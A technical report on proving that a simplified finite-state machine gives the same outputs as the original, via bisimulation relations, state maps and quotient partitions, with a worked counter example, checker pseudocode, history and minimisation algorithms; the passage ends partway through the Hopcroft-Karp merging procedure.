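# Bisimulation and quotient certificates: checking that a simplified finite-state system gives the same outputs on every input sequence

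## The two systems and the claim to be proved

A finite-state system is a mathematical model of a device with limited memory. At any moment the device is in one of finitely many states. Each input symbol moves it to a next state, and each state has an output. Engineers use such models for communication networks, automated factories, air traffic management and distributed software (Pola, Di Benedetto and De Santis, 2011, *Arenas of Finite State Machines*). Models of large systems soon grow too big to analyse, and a common remedy is to replace the model with a smaller one that has the same outputs. Anything proved about the small system's outputs also holds for the large one, provided that the two agree on every input sequence, however long. This agreement must itself be proved. For finite-state systems, the proof can be a finite list, called a certificate, which a short program can check entry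 by entry.

### Definitions

A finite-state system has a finite set of states, one of which is the start state, finite sets of input symbols and outputs, and two functions. The transition function δ gives the next state, δ(s, a), when the system reads input symbol a in state s. The output function gives the output, out(s), of each state s. Each state and input symbol have exactly one next state, so the system is deterministic and can process every input sequence. This model is called a Moore machine.

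On a sequence of n input symbols, the system passes through n + 1 states, beginning with the start state. This list of states is its run on the sequence. An outside observer sees the outputs of these states, the first of which appears before any input arrives. Two systems with the same input symbols are output-equivalent if they give the same outputs on every finite input sequence. It is enough to compare the last output of each run, because every earlier output is the last output of the run on a shorter sequence. In a Mealy machine, the main variant, outputs belong to transitions instead of states, so a sequence of n symbols yields n outputs, and comparing two states requires comparing their outputs on each input symbol.

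A state is reachable if some input sequence leads the system there from its start state. Unreachable states don't affect output-equivalence. For example, if we add a seventh state to a six-state system and no transition leads into it, the system still gives the same outputs on every input sequence, whatever output the new state has.

Textbooks often present the special case with two outputs, "accept" and "reject", and call such a system a deterministic automaton. The language of an automaton is the set of sequences on which its run ends in an accepting state, and two automata have the same language exactly when they are output-equivalent. Rutten's *Automata and Coinduction (An Exercise in Coalgebra)* covers this two-output case, but leaves out the start state and allows infinitely many states. Much of the theory is stated in terms of languages, and the arguments carry over easily to larger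 sets of outputs.

### Two counters

In the example used throughout this report, the original system reads 0s and 1s and counts the 1s modulo 6, returning to zero after every sixth 1. It outputs "yes" when the count is divisible by 3 and "no" otherwise. The proposed replacement is a counter with only three states.

| System | State | Output | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
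| Original | 0 (start) | yes | 0 | 1 |
| Original | 1 | no | 1 | 2 |
| Original | 2 | no | 2 | 3 |
| Original | 3 | yes | 3 | 4 |
| Original | 4 | no | 4 | 5 |
| Original | 5 | no | 5 | 0 |
| Simplified | A (start) | yes | A | B |
| Simplified | B | no | B | C |
| Simplified | C | no | C | A |

On the input 1011, the original system goes through states 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and the simplified system goes through states A, B, B, C, A. Both give the outputs yes, no, no, no, yes. The claim to be proved is that the two systems give the same outputs on every input sequence.

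Simple arithmetic shows that they do, since the remainder of a number on division by 6 determines its remainder on division by 3. But that argument depends on knowing what the states mean. It may not be available if the labels are removed from the table, or if the system has ten thousand states and was generated by a program. We therefore want a proof that uses only the table.

### Infinitely many sequences, finitely many pairs

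The original and the three-state counter give the same outputs on all 127 input sequences of at most six symbols, counting the empty one. If these runs were the only evidence about the original, they would not prove that the two systems agree on every sequence, because the original could be a counter modulo 7 that outputs "yes" in states 0, 3 and 6. That counter also agrees with the three-state counter on all 127 sequences. After seven 1s, however, it returns to state 0 and outputs "yes", while the three-state counter is in state B and outputs "no".

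Longer tests can still miss a fault. For any whole number k, a counter modulo 3k + 1 that outputs "yes" at multiples of 3 agrees with the three-state counter until the input contains 3k + 1 ones, and then disagrees. For any finite list of tests, k can be chosen large enough that every test misses the disagreement. Test results alone therefore can't prove that the systems agree on all sequences. The proof needs a further fact, such as a bound on the number of states in the box. With that bound, tests up to a certain length are enough.

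When the two counters run jointly on the same input, their future outputs depend only on their current states and the remaining input. One counter has six states and the other has three, so there are 18 possible pairs of states, and even a joint run of a million symbols can visit at most 18 different pairs. The next pair depends only on the present pair and the next symbol. The claim about infinitely many input sequences therefore reduces to the claim that the two states have equal outputs in each of the finitely many pairs a joint run can reach. For these two counters, a joint run can reach only six of the 18 pairs, which are (0, A), (1, B), (2, C), (3, A), (4, B) and (5, C).

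### Relations, partitions and quotients

*Kleene Algebra* (Kappé, Silva and Wagemaker, 2025) defines a relation between two sets as any set of pairs whose first member comes from one set and whose second comes from the other. The six pairs above form a relation between the states of the two counters, but so do all 18 pairs, and so does the empty set. The useful kind of relation is a bisimulation, in which related states have equal outputs and, on each input, move to related states. Rutten explains the idea through experiments in which an observer can look at a state's output and give it an input symbol. Two related states look the same to the observer, and the same input takes them to two states that again look the same, and so on without end.

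In the example, each state of the original has exactly one partner, so the relation is also a function from original states to simplified ones, which we call a state map. It sends 0 and 3 to A, 1 and 4 to B, and 2 and 5 to C. Rutten calls a state map that respects outputs and transitions a homomorphism, and notes that a function is a homomorphism exactly when its pairs form a bisimulation. In general, a relation can pair a state of either system with several states of the other.

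The same information can be expressed using only the original system, as a partition of its states into classes, with every state in exactly one class. In the example, the classes are {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. The quotient is the smaller system whose states are these classes. Its start state is the class that contains the original's start state. Each class has the same output as its members and moves to the class that its members move to. In the example, the quotient is the three-state counter with its states renamed.

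This only works if, on each input, all members of a class move to the same class. The coarser partition by output alone, {0, 3} and {1, 2, 4, 5}, fails this condition. States 1 and 2 have the same output, but on input 1 they move to states 2 and 3, whose outputs differ. The larger class therefore has no single next class on input 1, so this partition does not give a two-state quotient.

No other two-state system is output-equivalent to the three-state counter either. An output-equivalent system must be in three different states after no input, after 1 and after 11. Its output after no input differs from its output after the other two sequences, and one more 1 produces "yes" after 11 but "no" after 1. The three-state counter is therefore minimal, meaning that no output-equivalent system has fewer states. Pola and colleagues recall that the quotient by the largest bisimulation has the fewest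 states of any system bisimilar to the original, and that it is unique apart from the names of its states. The smaller system doesn't have to be minimal to be output-equivalent to the original, so a four-state replacement could also be correct.

### Finding and checking

A certificate is a finite object that lets someone check a claim without trusting whoever produced it. The list of six pairs, the state map and the partition can each serve as one. The log of 127 test runs cannot certify this claim, because repeating those runs would not show whether the two systems give the same outputs on any other input sequence.

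Finding a simplified system, finding a certificate that it matches the original, and checking that certificate are three separate tasks. The simplified system may come from an engineer's guess, a minimisation algorithm, or a program that generalised from the original's observed behaviour. Its origin is not evidence for or against a match, since a guess can be right and an algorithm can have a bug.

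Finding the certificate may take ingenuity or a long computation, but it can also take almost no extra work, since an algorithm that merges states produces a partition as it runs. In *Coalgebra, lecture 6*, Rot (2018) builds a bisimulation for a small automaton by starting from the pair of states he wants to prove equivalent and adding successor pairs until no new ones appear. He then remarks that one could have guessed the finished relation immediately. The checker uses only the two systems and the certificate, so its result doesn't depend on how the certificate was found.

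A checker can reject a certificate even when the claim is true. Suppose someone submits the single pair (0, A) as a certificate for the two counters. The checker must reject it, because on input 1 the pair moves to (1, B), which is not on the list, but the two counters still give the same outputs. In Rot's construction, the claim is refuted when following successor pairs from the starting pair leads to two states with unequal outputs. The inputs along the way form a separating input, a sequence on which the two systems give different outputs. If the simplified system is wrong, such a sequence exists and there is no valid certificate. The checker has to be correct because it must never accept a certificate for a false claim. The search programs can be large, fast and unreliable, since their mistakes can at worst waste time.

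### Where the idea came from

Edward Moore described machines with outputs on their states in "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines", a 1956 paper about what an experimenter can learn about a machine by feeding it inputs and watching its outputs. George Mealy's *A Method for Synthesizing Sequential Circuits* draws on Moore and on David Huffman, and has sections on when two circuits are equivalent and how to reduce a circuit. The motive for reducing circuits was that those with fewer states are generally cheaper to build. Methods for minimising a deterministic machine go back to Huffman and Moore in the 1950s.

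Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns made partitions a subject in their own right. Their book *Algebraic structure theory of sequential machines* (1966) studies partitions of the state set with the "substitution property", which requires that, on each input, all members of a class move into the same class. The crude partition above violates this condition. Hartmanis and Stearns wanted to do more than shrink machines. According to Steinby's *On Pair Algebras and State-Information in Automata* (1973), they used such partitions to break a machine into component machines and to follow the flow of information through a network of them.

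The relation between two different systems came from the study of programs. In 1970 Robin Milner, then at Swansea, wrote a memo, reproduced in *where simulation came from* (2025), about programmers who choose an "unnatural" representation for their data because it runs faster. One of his examples is a program that replaces every occurrence of a character in a text with another text, and that stores its texts as arrays. The programmer has in mind a simpler program that works on strings directly, and some correspondence links the states of the two. Milner called this correspondence a simulation and showed that if the ideal program is correct, so is the real one. The published version, Milner (1971), *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs*, adds a technique for proving simulation and notes its analogy with Robert Floyd's method for proving programs correct, which attaches conditions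 to points in a program and checks that each step preserves them.

Davide Sangiorgi, a former doctoral student of Milner's, singled out this technique as perhaps Milner's most important contribution in those papers. It involves writing down the set of related pairs and checking each pair locally, without looking at whole runs. The set of pairs is in effect a certificate, and the procedure that checks them is its checker. The underlying relation was less new. Victor Yodaiken stresses in *Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra* (2022) that Milner himself pointed to the notion of "covering" in Abraham Ginzburg's work on automata. Researchers in modal logic and set theory also discovered bisimulation at roughly the same time, as Sangiorgi recounts in *Origins of bisimulation and coinduction* (2011).

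David Park of the University of Warwick introduced the two-way version in 1981, in *Concurrency and Automata on Infinite Sequences*. Park wanted to prove equivalences between automata that model concurrent programs, and credited the method to Milner's simulation. Milner had treated two programs as equivalent when each simulates the other, possibly through two unrelated correspondences. Park required a single relation that works in both directions. This change doesn't affect which deterministic systems count as equivalent, but it does for nondeterministic systems. Park also proved that two deterministic finite automata accept the same sequences exactly when a bisimulation relates their start states. The method therefore never certifies a false equivalence, and whenever a simplified system is output-equivalent to the original, there is a relation that proves it, with no more pairs than the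 product of the two numbers of states.

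## Writing a certificate and checking it

The original system starts in state s₀ and the simplified one in state t₀. The simplified system's transition and output functions are δ′ and out′. A relation R between the two systems' states certifies that they are output-equivalent if it meets three conditions.

- Start condition: the pair (s₀, t₀) is in R.
- Output condition: for every pair (s, t) in R, out(s) = out′(t).
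- Transition condition: for every pair (s, t) in R and every input symbol a, the pair (δ(s, a), δ′(t, a)) is also in R.

The output and transition conditions make R a bisimulation. Kappé and colleagues define bisimulation with only these two conditions because their automata have no start states. The start condition connects the bisimulation to a claim about two particular systems.

For a state map h, the conditions become equations: h(s₀) = t₀ and, for every state s and input symbol a, out′(h(s)) = out(s) and h(δ(s, a)) = δ′(h(s), a). The last equation means that taking a step and then applying h gives the same state as applying h and then taking the step. Proofs that a program implements its specification, such as those for the seL4 operating-system kernel, are based on the same idea, according to *where simulation came from*.

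The equations must hold for every input symbol. Vaandrager and Melse (2025), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, use state maps between Mealy machines that may lack some transitions, and they require the equations only where the first machine has a transition. Such a map no longer proves equivalence. For example, their tree recording the results of a finite set of tests has a state map into every machine that passes those tests, including faulty ones.

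### From a partition to a quotient

The quotient is built from a partition of the original's states in which any two states in the same class have equal outputs and, on each input symbol, move to states that share a class. Its states are the classes, and [s] is the class that contains s. State [s] has output out(s) and moves to [δ(s, a)] on input a.

These rules use one member of the class, so they define a system only if every member gives the same result. Let r be another member of [s]. By assumption, r has the same output as s, and δ(r, a) is in the same class as δ(s, a). Each class therefore has one output and one next class on each input. The function that sends every state to its class satisfies the equations for a state map, because the rules for the quotient are those same equations.

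Conversely, every state map h gives a partition that puts two states in the same class if h sends them to the same state. If h(s) = h(r), then s and r have equal outputs, and h sends both δ(s, a) and δ(r, a) to δ′(h(s), a). The partition therefore respects outputs and transitions. If h also reaches every state of the simplified system, the quotient is that system with its states renamed. *BQ-NCO* (Drakulic, Michel and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a more general kind of system.

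*BQ-NCO* is about neural networks that solve routing problems, such as finding the shortest tour through a set of cities, one step at a time. Each state of the original process is a partial tour, the sequence of cities visited so far. The possible continuations and their lengths depend only on the starting city, the last city visited and the cities still to visit, so partial tours that agree on these can share a class. With ten cities besides the starting one, there are 9,864,101 partial tours but only 5,121 classes.

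A partition can also come from a relation between the original system and itself. In the modulo-6 counter, the pairs (0, 3), (1, 4) and (2, 5), together with their reversals, form a bisimulation. Kappé and colleagues prove that any such bisimulation yields a quotient. They enlarge it to an equivalence relation by pairing each state with itself, reversing each pair, and pairing states linked by a chain of pairs. Only the pairs in the original bisimulation need checking, because equal outputs and equal next classes carry over along a chain. For the counter, this gives the partition {0, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 5}.

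### Why a valid certificate proves the claim

If R meets the three conditions, the two systems are output-equivalent. The proof is by induction on the length of the input sequence, and it shows that after every sequence, the pair of states the systems have reached is in R.

For the empty sequence, the two systems are in s₀ and t₀, and the start condition puts this pair in R.

Now assume that the statement holds for all sequences of n symbols. Any sequence of n + 1 symbols is a sequence w of n symbols followed by a symbol a. After w, the systems are in states s and t, and (s, t) is in R by assumption. On a, they move to δ(s, a) and δ′(t, a). This new pair is in R by the transition condition, which completes the induction.

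The output condition now shows that the two systems have equal outputs after every sequence, so they are output-equivalent.

Kappé and colleagues remove the first symbol of the sequence instead of the last, and prove the result for all related pairs at once. Their version therefore also shows that any two related states, not just the start states, give the same outputs from then on. They state it for automata with two possible outputs, but the proof depends only on whether outputs are equal, so it works for any set of outputs. *Coalgebraic Tools for Bisimilarity and Decorated Trace Semantics* (2015) treats Moore machines with any set of outputs and describes a state's behaviour as a function from input words to outputs. The proof also works for infinite systems, but finiteness ensures that someone can write down the whole certificate and check it.

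### Leaving out a condition

A checker that omitted any one of the conditions would accept false claims.

Without the start condition, the empty relation would certify any two systems as equivalent, because it contains no pair that could violate the other two conditions. A less obvious error is to use the correct six pairs for the two counters when the three-state counter starts in B instead of A. All six pairs still meet the output and transition conditions, but the systems disagree before any input, because state 0 outputs "yes" and B outputs "no".

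Without the output condition, the relation that contains every pair of states would pass the check for any two systems with the same input symbols. For instance, it would certify that the modulo-6 counter is equivalent to a one-state system that always outputs "no".

Without the transition condition, a single pair could certify a system that gives different outputs. Let Y be the only state of a system that always outputs "yes". The pair (0, Y) meets the start and output conditions, but after a single 1 the modulo-6 counter outputs "no". Checking transitions only on the input symbol 0 would not reveal the difference, because neither system changes state on 0.

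Skipping even one transition check can let a false claim through. Take the modulo-7 counter that outputs "yes" in states 0, 3 and 6, and pair its states 0 to 6 with A, B, C, A, B, C and A. The start check, all seven output checks and 13 of the 14 transition checks pass. The remaining check fails because input 1 takes (6, A) to (0, B), which is not on the list. A modulo-(3k + 1) counter with the same kind of list needs 9k + 4 checks, and exactly one fails. When k is large, a random sample of the checks would usually miss that failure.

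### Every true claim has a certificate

Now suppose the two systems are output-equivalent. Let R be the set of all pairs of states that they reach when both run on the same finite input sequence. Then R meets the three conditions.

- The empty sequence leads to (s₀, t₀), so the start condition holds.
- If the systems reach (s, t) on a sequence w, their outputs after w are equal because the systems are output-equivalent. The output condition therefore holds.
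- If they reach (s, t) on w, they reach (δ(s, a), δ′(t, a)) on w followed by a. The transition condition therefore holds.

There are infinitely many input sequences, but R contains at most mn pairs, where m is the number of states in the original system and n is the number in the simplified one.

Every valid certificate contains this R, because the start condition requires the pair (s₀, t₀) and the transition condition then requires every other pair that a joint run can reach. Kappé and colleagues prove completeness with the largest bisimulation, which contains every pair of states that give the same outputs on all further inputs. Every valid certificate is a subset of this largest bisimulation. For the modulo-6 counter and the three-state counter, the largest bisimulation equals R, so the six pairs are the only relation that a correct checker can accept.

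Completeness depends on the kind of system. Rot notes that two states can behave alike without being related by any bisimulation in some kinds of state-based system, but that this doesn't happen in most kinds that interest researchers, including deterministic automata.

### The checker

The conditions translate directly into a program:

```
check(R):
    if (s₀, t₀) is not in R: reject
    for each pair (s, t) in R:
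        if out(s) ≠ out′(t): reject
        for each input symbol a:
            if (δ(s, a), δ′(t, a)) is not in R: reject
    accept
```

A practical version must also reject a list containing states the systems don't have. For p pairs and k input symbols, the program makes at most 1 + p + pk checks, each taking a few table lookups. It doesn't simulate any runs and can check the pairs in any order, so several computers can share the work if each can look up pairs in the whole list. When a check fails, the program can report the pair and the input symbol responsible.

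For the modulo-6 counter, the start check finds (0, A) on the list. The table below contains the remaining checks.

| Pair | Outputs | Next pair on 0 | Next pair on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, A) | yes, yes | (0, A) | (1, B) |
| (1, B) | no, no | (1, B) | (2, C) |
| (2, C) | no, no | (2, C) | (3, A) |
| (3, A) | yes, yes | (3, A) | (4, B) |
| (4, B) | no, no | (4, B) | (5, C) |
| (5, C) | no, no | (5, C) | (0, A) |

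The outputs agree in all six rows, and each of the 12 next pairs appears in the first column. Including the start check, these 19 checks prove that the counters give the same outputs on every input sequence.

Checking the partition {0, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 5} takes even less work if the quotient is the simplified system. The checker picks one member of each class, say 0, 1 and 2, and compares the other member with it, which takes three output comparisons and six transition comparisons in total. If the simplified system is supplied separately, the checker must also confirm that it matches the quotient.

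The same method rejects the coarser partition into P = {0, 3} and Q = {1, 2, 4, 5}. This partition passes the output comparisons, but the states in Q do not all move to the same class on input 1. Choosing a single next class for Q gives a wrong system either way. If Q stays in Q on input 1, the partition, used as a state map, passes 17 of the 19 checks and fails at states 2 and 5, which move into P. The systems then disagree after the input 111, when the original outputs "yes" and the replacement outputs "no". If Q moves to P instead, the checks fail at states 1 and 4, and the systems disagree after 11. Splitting Q by where its states go on input 1 fixes the problem and gives {1, 4} and {2, 5}. Minimisation algorithms find partitions by repeating such splits.

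Checking a relation can take as long as finding it. Rot's search procedure keeps a list of the pairs it has accepted and another of the pairs it still has to examine. At every stage, each accepted pair has equal outputs, and its next pairs are on one of the two lists. When no pairs remain to be examined, the accepted pairs form a bisimulation, which can be saved as a certificate. According to *Sound up-to techniques and Complete abstract domains* (2018), the search takes time proportional to the size of the finished relation in the worst case, and hence to the square of the number of states. A checker that reads the whole relation must go through the same number of pairs. For systems small enough to list, the main benefit of a separate check is therefore that a much simpler program can confirm the result of a complicated one.

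### When a state map is enough

A state map lists one partner for each original state, so it is usually the more convenient certificate. Such a map always exists if the systems are output-equivalent, the simplified system is minimal, and every state of the original is reachable.

To construct h, take a state s of the original, choose an input sequence w that leads there, and let h(s) be the state that the simplified system reaches on w. If another sequence v also leads the original to s, the original gives the same outputs on all further inputs after w as after v. Since the systems are output-equivalent, the two states that the simplified system reaches on w and v must also give the same outputs on all further inputs. A minimal system can't have two different states of this kind, because merging all such states would produce a smaller system with the same outputs. The two sequences therefore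 lead the simplified system to the same state, so h(s) doesn't depend on which one we choose.

The map h satisfies the equations for a state map. The empty sequence gives h(s₀) = t₀, and output-equivalence gives s and h(s) equal outputs. If w leads to s, then w followed by a leads to δ(s, a), so h(δ(s, a)) = δ′(h(s), a). Rutten proves the corresponding theorem for automata, that the reachable part of any automaton maps onto the minimal automaton for its language.

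If the simplified system isn't minimal, there may be no state map. For example, suppose the original has a single state X, which outputs "yes" and returns to itself on every input. The other system has two states, P and Q, which both output "yes" and move to each other on every input. If P is the start state, a state map must send X to P. Since X moves to itself, P would also have to move to itself, but it moves to Q. The relation {(X, P), (X, Q)} still meets all three conditions.

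In that example, the proposed replacement is larger than the original, and a state map exists in the opposite direction. Kappé and colleagues give a case with no state map in either direction, using a cycle of three states and a cycle of two in which all five states behave alike. Replacing the three-state cycle with the two-state one is a correct simplification, although a single state would do. After three steps, the larger cycle is back at its start state but the smaller one is not, so a state map would have to send the larger cycle's start state to two different states. The same problem arises in the other direction after two steps. The only valid certificate in relation form contains all six pairs, because a joint run visits every pair before it repeats.

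State maps still exist in such a case, but they start from a third system. Rutten observes that a bisimulation is itself an automaton whose states are the related pairs. Each pair has the output that its two members share and moves to the pair of their next states. One state map sends each pair to its first member, in the original system, and another sends it to its second member, in the simplified system. For the two cycles, the third system is a cycle of six states that maps onto both.

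A partition can also certify that the two cycles are equivalent if it covers the states of both systems. *Symbolic Algorithms for Language Equivalence and Kleene Algebra with Tests* (2014) points out that two automata placed side by side form a single automaton. A partition of the combined states then certifies equivalence if it respects outputs and transitions and puts the two start states in the same class. A single class of all five states is enough for the cycles, while the two counters have the classes {0, 3, A}, {1, 4, B} and {2, 5, C}.

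Relations that are not functions also arise when two designs store the same information differently. *Relational Dualities and Bisimulation* (2026) gives an example of two buffers that each hold one number. One keeps it in either a left or a right slot, and the other in one of three slots, as might happen in a cluster of machines whose internal structure is hidden from users. The natural relation pairs any two full buffers that hold the same number, whichever slots they use. These buffers choose their slots nondeterministically, so they require a more general definition of bisimulation, but the reason for using a relation is the same.

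### Covering only some of the states

The original system may have states that it never enters, and a certificate can leave them out. Suppose a circuit stores the modulo-6 count in three bits, so it has eight states, one for each bit pattern. If it outputs "error" in state 110 (6), no state map can cover all eight states, because no state of the three-state counter outputs "error". The circuit is still output-equivalent to that counter, because it starts at 0 and never reaches 6 or 7.

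The solution is to define the state map only on a set C of original states. C must contain the start state and be closed under transitions, meaning that every transition from a state in C leads to a state in C. The equations for a state map then need to hold only for states in C. The soundness proof still works because a run that starts in C never leaves C.

Rutten calls a closed set of states, with its outputs and transitions, a subautomaton. The smallest one that contains the start state consists of exactly the reachable states. C may be larger, so the checker doesn't have to work out which states are reachable. A larger set may also be easier to describe. In the circuit, C consists of the states whose stored number is less than 6. This condition is an inductive invariant, meaning it is true at the start and every step preserves it.

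A relation needs no separate closure check. The original states in its pairs include the start state, by the start condition, and are closed under transitions, by the transition condition. But a checker for a partial state map must confirm that the map has an entry for every next state. If it ignored transitions that leave C and received the usual map on states 0 to 5 for the modulo-7 counter, it would skip the only problematic transition, from 5 to 6 on input 1, and certify that the modulo-7 counter is equivalent to the three-state one.

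## Computing the certificate

Two kinds of algorithm find certificates for systems listed state by state. Splitting algorithms find the coarsest valid partition of one system's states, and the quotient by this partition is the smallest possible replacement for the system. A partition is valid if the states in each class have equal outputs and, on each input, all move to the same class. Merging algorithms determine whether two systems are output-equivalent.

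### Splitting

Splitting, also known as partition refinement, starts by grouping states into classes by output. It then repeatedly divides any class whose members move to different classes on the same input symbol, separating them according to where they move. It stops when no such class remains.

For the modulo-6 counter, the starting classes are {0, 3}, with output "yes", and {1, 2, 4, 5}, with output "no". Input 0 leaves every state unchanged, so only input 1 can cause a split. On input 1, states 1 and 4 move to 2 and 5, inside the larger class, while states 2 and 5 move to 3 and 0, outside it. The larger class therefore splits into {1, 4} and {2, 5}. Now 0 and 3 both move into {1, 4}, 1 and 4 both move into {2, 5}, and 2 and 5 both move into {0, 3}. No class splits further, so the process stops.

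The same procedure can compare two systems placed side by side. Hruška, Lengál and Vojnar describe in *Testing Equivalence of NFAs using Congruence* how to minimise the combined system and check whether the start states end up in the same class. The start states of the two counters, 0 and A, are both in the class {0, 3, A}.

### Why the result is the smallest system

Every split adds a class, and n states can form at most n classes, so the process must stop. The final partition is valid because otherwise there would be another class to split.

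The final partition is also the coarsest valid one. To prove this, let V be any valid partition. We show by induction that splitting never separates two states that share a class of V. The starting classes don't separate them, because they have equal outputs. Suppose that no split so far has separated any such pair, and let s and t share a class of V. On each input symbol a, the states δ(s, a) and δ(t, a) also share a class of V, so they are still together in the current partition. The next split therefore doesn't separate s and t. Every class of V thus lies inside a class of the final partition. Only one valid partition can have this property for every V, so the order of the splits doesn't affect the result.

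The quotient is minimal if we remove unreachable states first. The final partition is at least as coarse as the valid partition that groups states with the same outputs on all further inputs. It can't be coarser, because states in the same class of a valid partition give the same outputs on all further inputs. So for any two final classes, some input sequence v produces different outputs from the two classes. Let w₁ and w₂ be input sequences that lead to these classes. An output-equivalent system must be in different states after w₁ and w₂, because otherwise v would produce the same outputs after both. It therefore needs at least one state for each class.

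### The smaller half

Moore's original version works in rounds. Each round examines every transition, so with n states and k input symbols it takes time proportional to kn. There are usually few rounds. *Minimization of Automata* (Berstel, Boasson and colleagues, 2010) reports Julien David's proof that the average time over all automata with n states grows only as n log log n.

The worst case is much slower. One example is a chain with one input symbol, in which state 1 moves to state 2, state 2 to state 3, and so on up to state n, which stays where it is. Only state n has a different output. The first round separates state n − 1 from the others, the next separates state n − 2, and so on. Each round separates only one state but examines all n transitions again, so a chain of a million states takes about 10¹² transition checks.

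John Hopcroft's 1971 algorithm avoids this by working backwards. It picks a class W and an input symbol a, finds the states that move into W on a, and splits every class that contains both these states and others. The time this takes depends on the number of transitions into W, which may be far smaller than the total number in the system. The algorithm keeps a waiting list of the class and symbol pairs it still has to use.

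The main saving comes from adding only the smaller part to this list when a class P that has already been used splits into P′ and P″. Suppose the algorithm has already used P with the symbol a. Then in every current class, either all members or none move into P on a. Using P′ separates the states that move into P′ from the rest of their class. If all members of a class move into P, the rest move into P″, because each state has only one next state on a. Using P″ as well would therefore change nothing. If P is still waiting on the list, both parts must replace it.

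For a given state and input symbol, each time the algorithm uses the class containing that state, the class is at most half as large as it was the time before. This can happen at most about log₂ n times, or 20 times for a million states. Each transition therefore takes at most about log₂ n steps, and the total is proportional to kn log n, compared with kn² for the worst case of Moore's method. Jacobs and Wissmann (2022) write in *Fast Coalgebraic Bisimilarity Minimization* that the same trick underlies all known minimisation algorithms with good worst-case times.

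On the modulo-6 counter, Hopcroft's algorithm starts with {0, 3}, the smaller of the two output classes. On input 1, states 2 and 5 move into this class, which splits the larger class into {2, 5} and {1, 4}. These are the same size, so the algorithm can use either one next, say {2, 5}. It finds no more splits after examining eight transitions in total. Moore's method needs two rounds of 12 transitions each. On the long chain, Hopcroft's algorithm examines each transition at most once.

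Robert Paige and Robert Tarjan extended the idea in 1987 to systems in which a state can have several next states on the same input. A state can then move into both P′ and P″, so knowing which states move into P′ no longer determines which move into P″. Their algorithm keeps a second, coarser partition of the classes it has already used. As *Explaining Behavioural Inequivalence Generically in Quasilinear Time* (2021) describes it, each step takes a coarse class that contains several current classes, picks one of these with at most half of the states, and separates it from the remainder. A current class can then split into states that move only into the chosen part, states that move only into the remainder, and states that move into both. The algorithm counts each state's transitions into the coarse class, so it can find these three groups without searching the remainder. For m transitions,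 it takes time proportional to (m + n) log n, while an earlier algorithm by Paris Kanellakis and Scott Smolka took time proportional to mn. For the deterministic systems in this report, m equals kn, and the bound is the same as Hopcroft's.

### Can splitting be faster?

Groote, Martens and de Vink (2022), in *Lowerbounds for Bisimulation by Partition Refinement*, proved that no splitting method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. They define a splitting method as one that separates two states only when their transitions lead to different classes of the current partition. They measure its work by the number of states it moves to new classes. The largest part of a divided class stays in place and is not counted.

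Their proof uses systems whose states are all the strings of k bits. The output of a string is its first bit, and there are k − 1 input symbols. Symbol i has no effect if bit i + 1 is 0. If bit i + 1 is 1, the symbol flips bit i and sets every bit after it to 0. At each stage of splitting, a class consists of all strings with a certain beginning. If this beginning has i bits, only symbol i can divide the class, because it leaves strings whose next bit is 0 in the class and sends the rest to another class. The two halves are always equal in size, so each split must move half the class. Separating all n = 2ᵏ strings therefore requires ½n(k − 1) moves, which is almost ten million for k = 20. A more elaborate construction gives a similar bound with only two input symbols. Christoph Berkholz, Paul Bonsma and Martin Grohe had already obtained a related bound in *Tight Lower and Upper Bounds for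 the Complexity of Canonical Colour Refinement* (2015), but they counted transitions instead of states.

Other methods can be faster in special cases, such as systems with a single input symbol, where every run eventually enters a cycle. Paige, Tarjan and Robert Bonic find the shortest repeating pattern of outputs on each cycle, then work backwards through the states that lead into it. If the modulo-6 counter reads only 1s, for example, the pattern is "yes, no, no", so three states are enough. This method takes time proportional to n. Groote and colleagues examined whether this approach could help with more input symbols. They gave splitting methods the correct classes for all the closed parts of a system in which runs end up, without counting the time needed to find them, and the lower bound still held. They leave open whether a different kind of method could be faster.

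Any splitting method needs n − 2 successive steps on the long chain, however many processors share the work, because the chain allows only one order of splits. The algorithm in *A linear parallel algorithm to compute bisimulation and relational coarsest partitions* (2021) takes time proportional to n, which matches this limit, using as many processors as there are states or transitions, whichever number is larger.

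A method based on pairs of states can finish in far fewer rounds, but the straightforward version needs n⁶ processors. Heemstra, Martens and Wijs (2025) ran this version on a graphics processor (GPU) in *Evaluating Massively Parallel Algorithms for DFA Minimisation, Equivalence Checking and Inclusion Checking*. It took 67 seconds to minimise a system with 89 states and did not finish within five minutes on one with 144.

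### Splitting in practice

Heemstra and colleagues also tested three splitting methods on the same hardware. The simplest compares each state with one representative of its class and divides a class into at most two parts per round. Another sorts the states by the classes they move to, which takes longer per round but can divide a class into many parts at once. The third, their own method, first computes where 2, 4, 8 and more repetitions of each input symbol lead, to detect distant differences early.

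| System | States | Two-way splits | Sorting | Repeated symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle with one input symbol | 317,811 | 5.3 s | 178 s | 0.05 s |
| Bit strings, as in the lower-bound proof | 8,388,608 | 0.17 s | 5.6 s | 1.6 s |
| Model from an industrial test collection | 74,958 | 7.2 s | 0.12 s | 182 s |

Each method is the fastest on one of these systems, and the number of states alone doesn't predict the running time well. The bit strings are the worst case for a single processor, but they need few rounds. The simplest method minimised a version with 67 million states in 1.5 seconds. The researchers recommend sorting for models of real protocols and concurrent systems.

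An ordinary computer can also handle large systems. Jacobs and Wissmann's tool Boa works for many kinds of system, including probabilistic ones. On one core of a 2019 laptop, it minimised a system with 34 million states and 165 million transitions in 35 seconds, using 2.8 gigabytes of memory. The more specialised toolset mCRL2 took 312 seconds and used 16.7 gigabytes. Boa was faster here even though its worst-case bound is higher than that of the best specialised algorithms.

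The two tools found the same number of classes on every test file, which Jacobs and Wissmann take as evidence that the results are correct. A checker could confirm that Boa's partition is valid by going through the transitions once. That check would prove that the smaller system behaves like the original, but it would not rule out a coarser valid partition. The agreement between the tools is mainly useful as evidence that no such partition exists.

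### Merging

If someone has already proposed a replacement, you can check it without finding the smallest system. Hopcroft and Richard Karp published a more direct method in 1971. It assumes that the two start states match and works out which other states must then match. For instance, if states 1 and 4 both match state B, they must also match each other.

The algorithm groups the states of both systems into sets, starting with each state in its own set. It stores the sets in a union-find structure, where each set is a tree identified by the state at its root. To test whether two states are in the same set, the algorithm follows links from each state to its root and compares the roots. To merge two sets, it links one root to the other.

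```
put (s₀, t₀) on the list
while the list is not empty:
    remove a pair (s, t)
    if s and t are in the same set: go on to the next pair
    if out(s) ≠ out′(t): report a conflict and stop
    merge the sets of s and t
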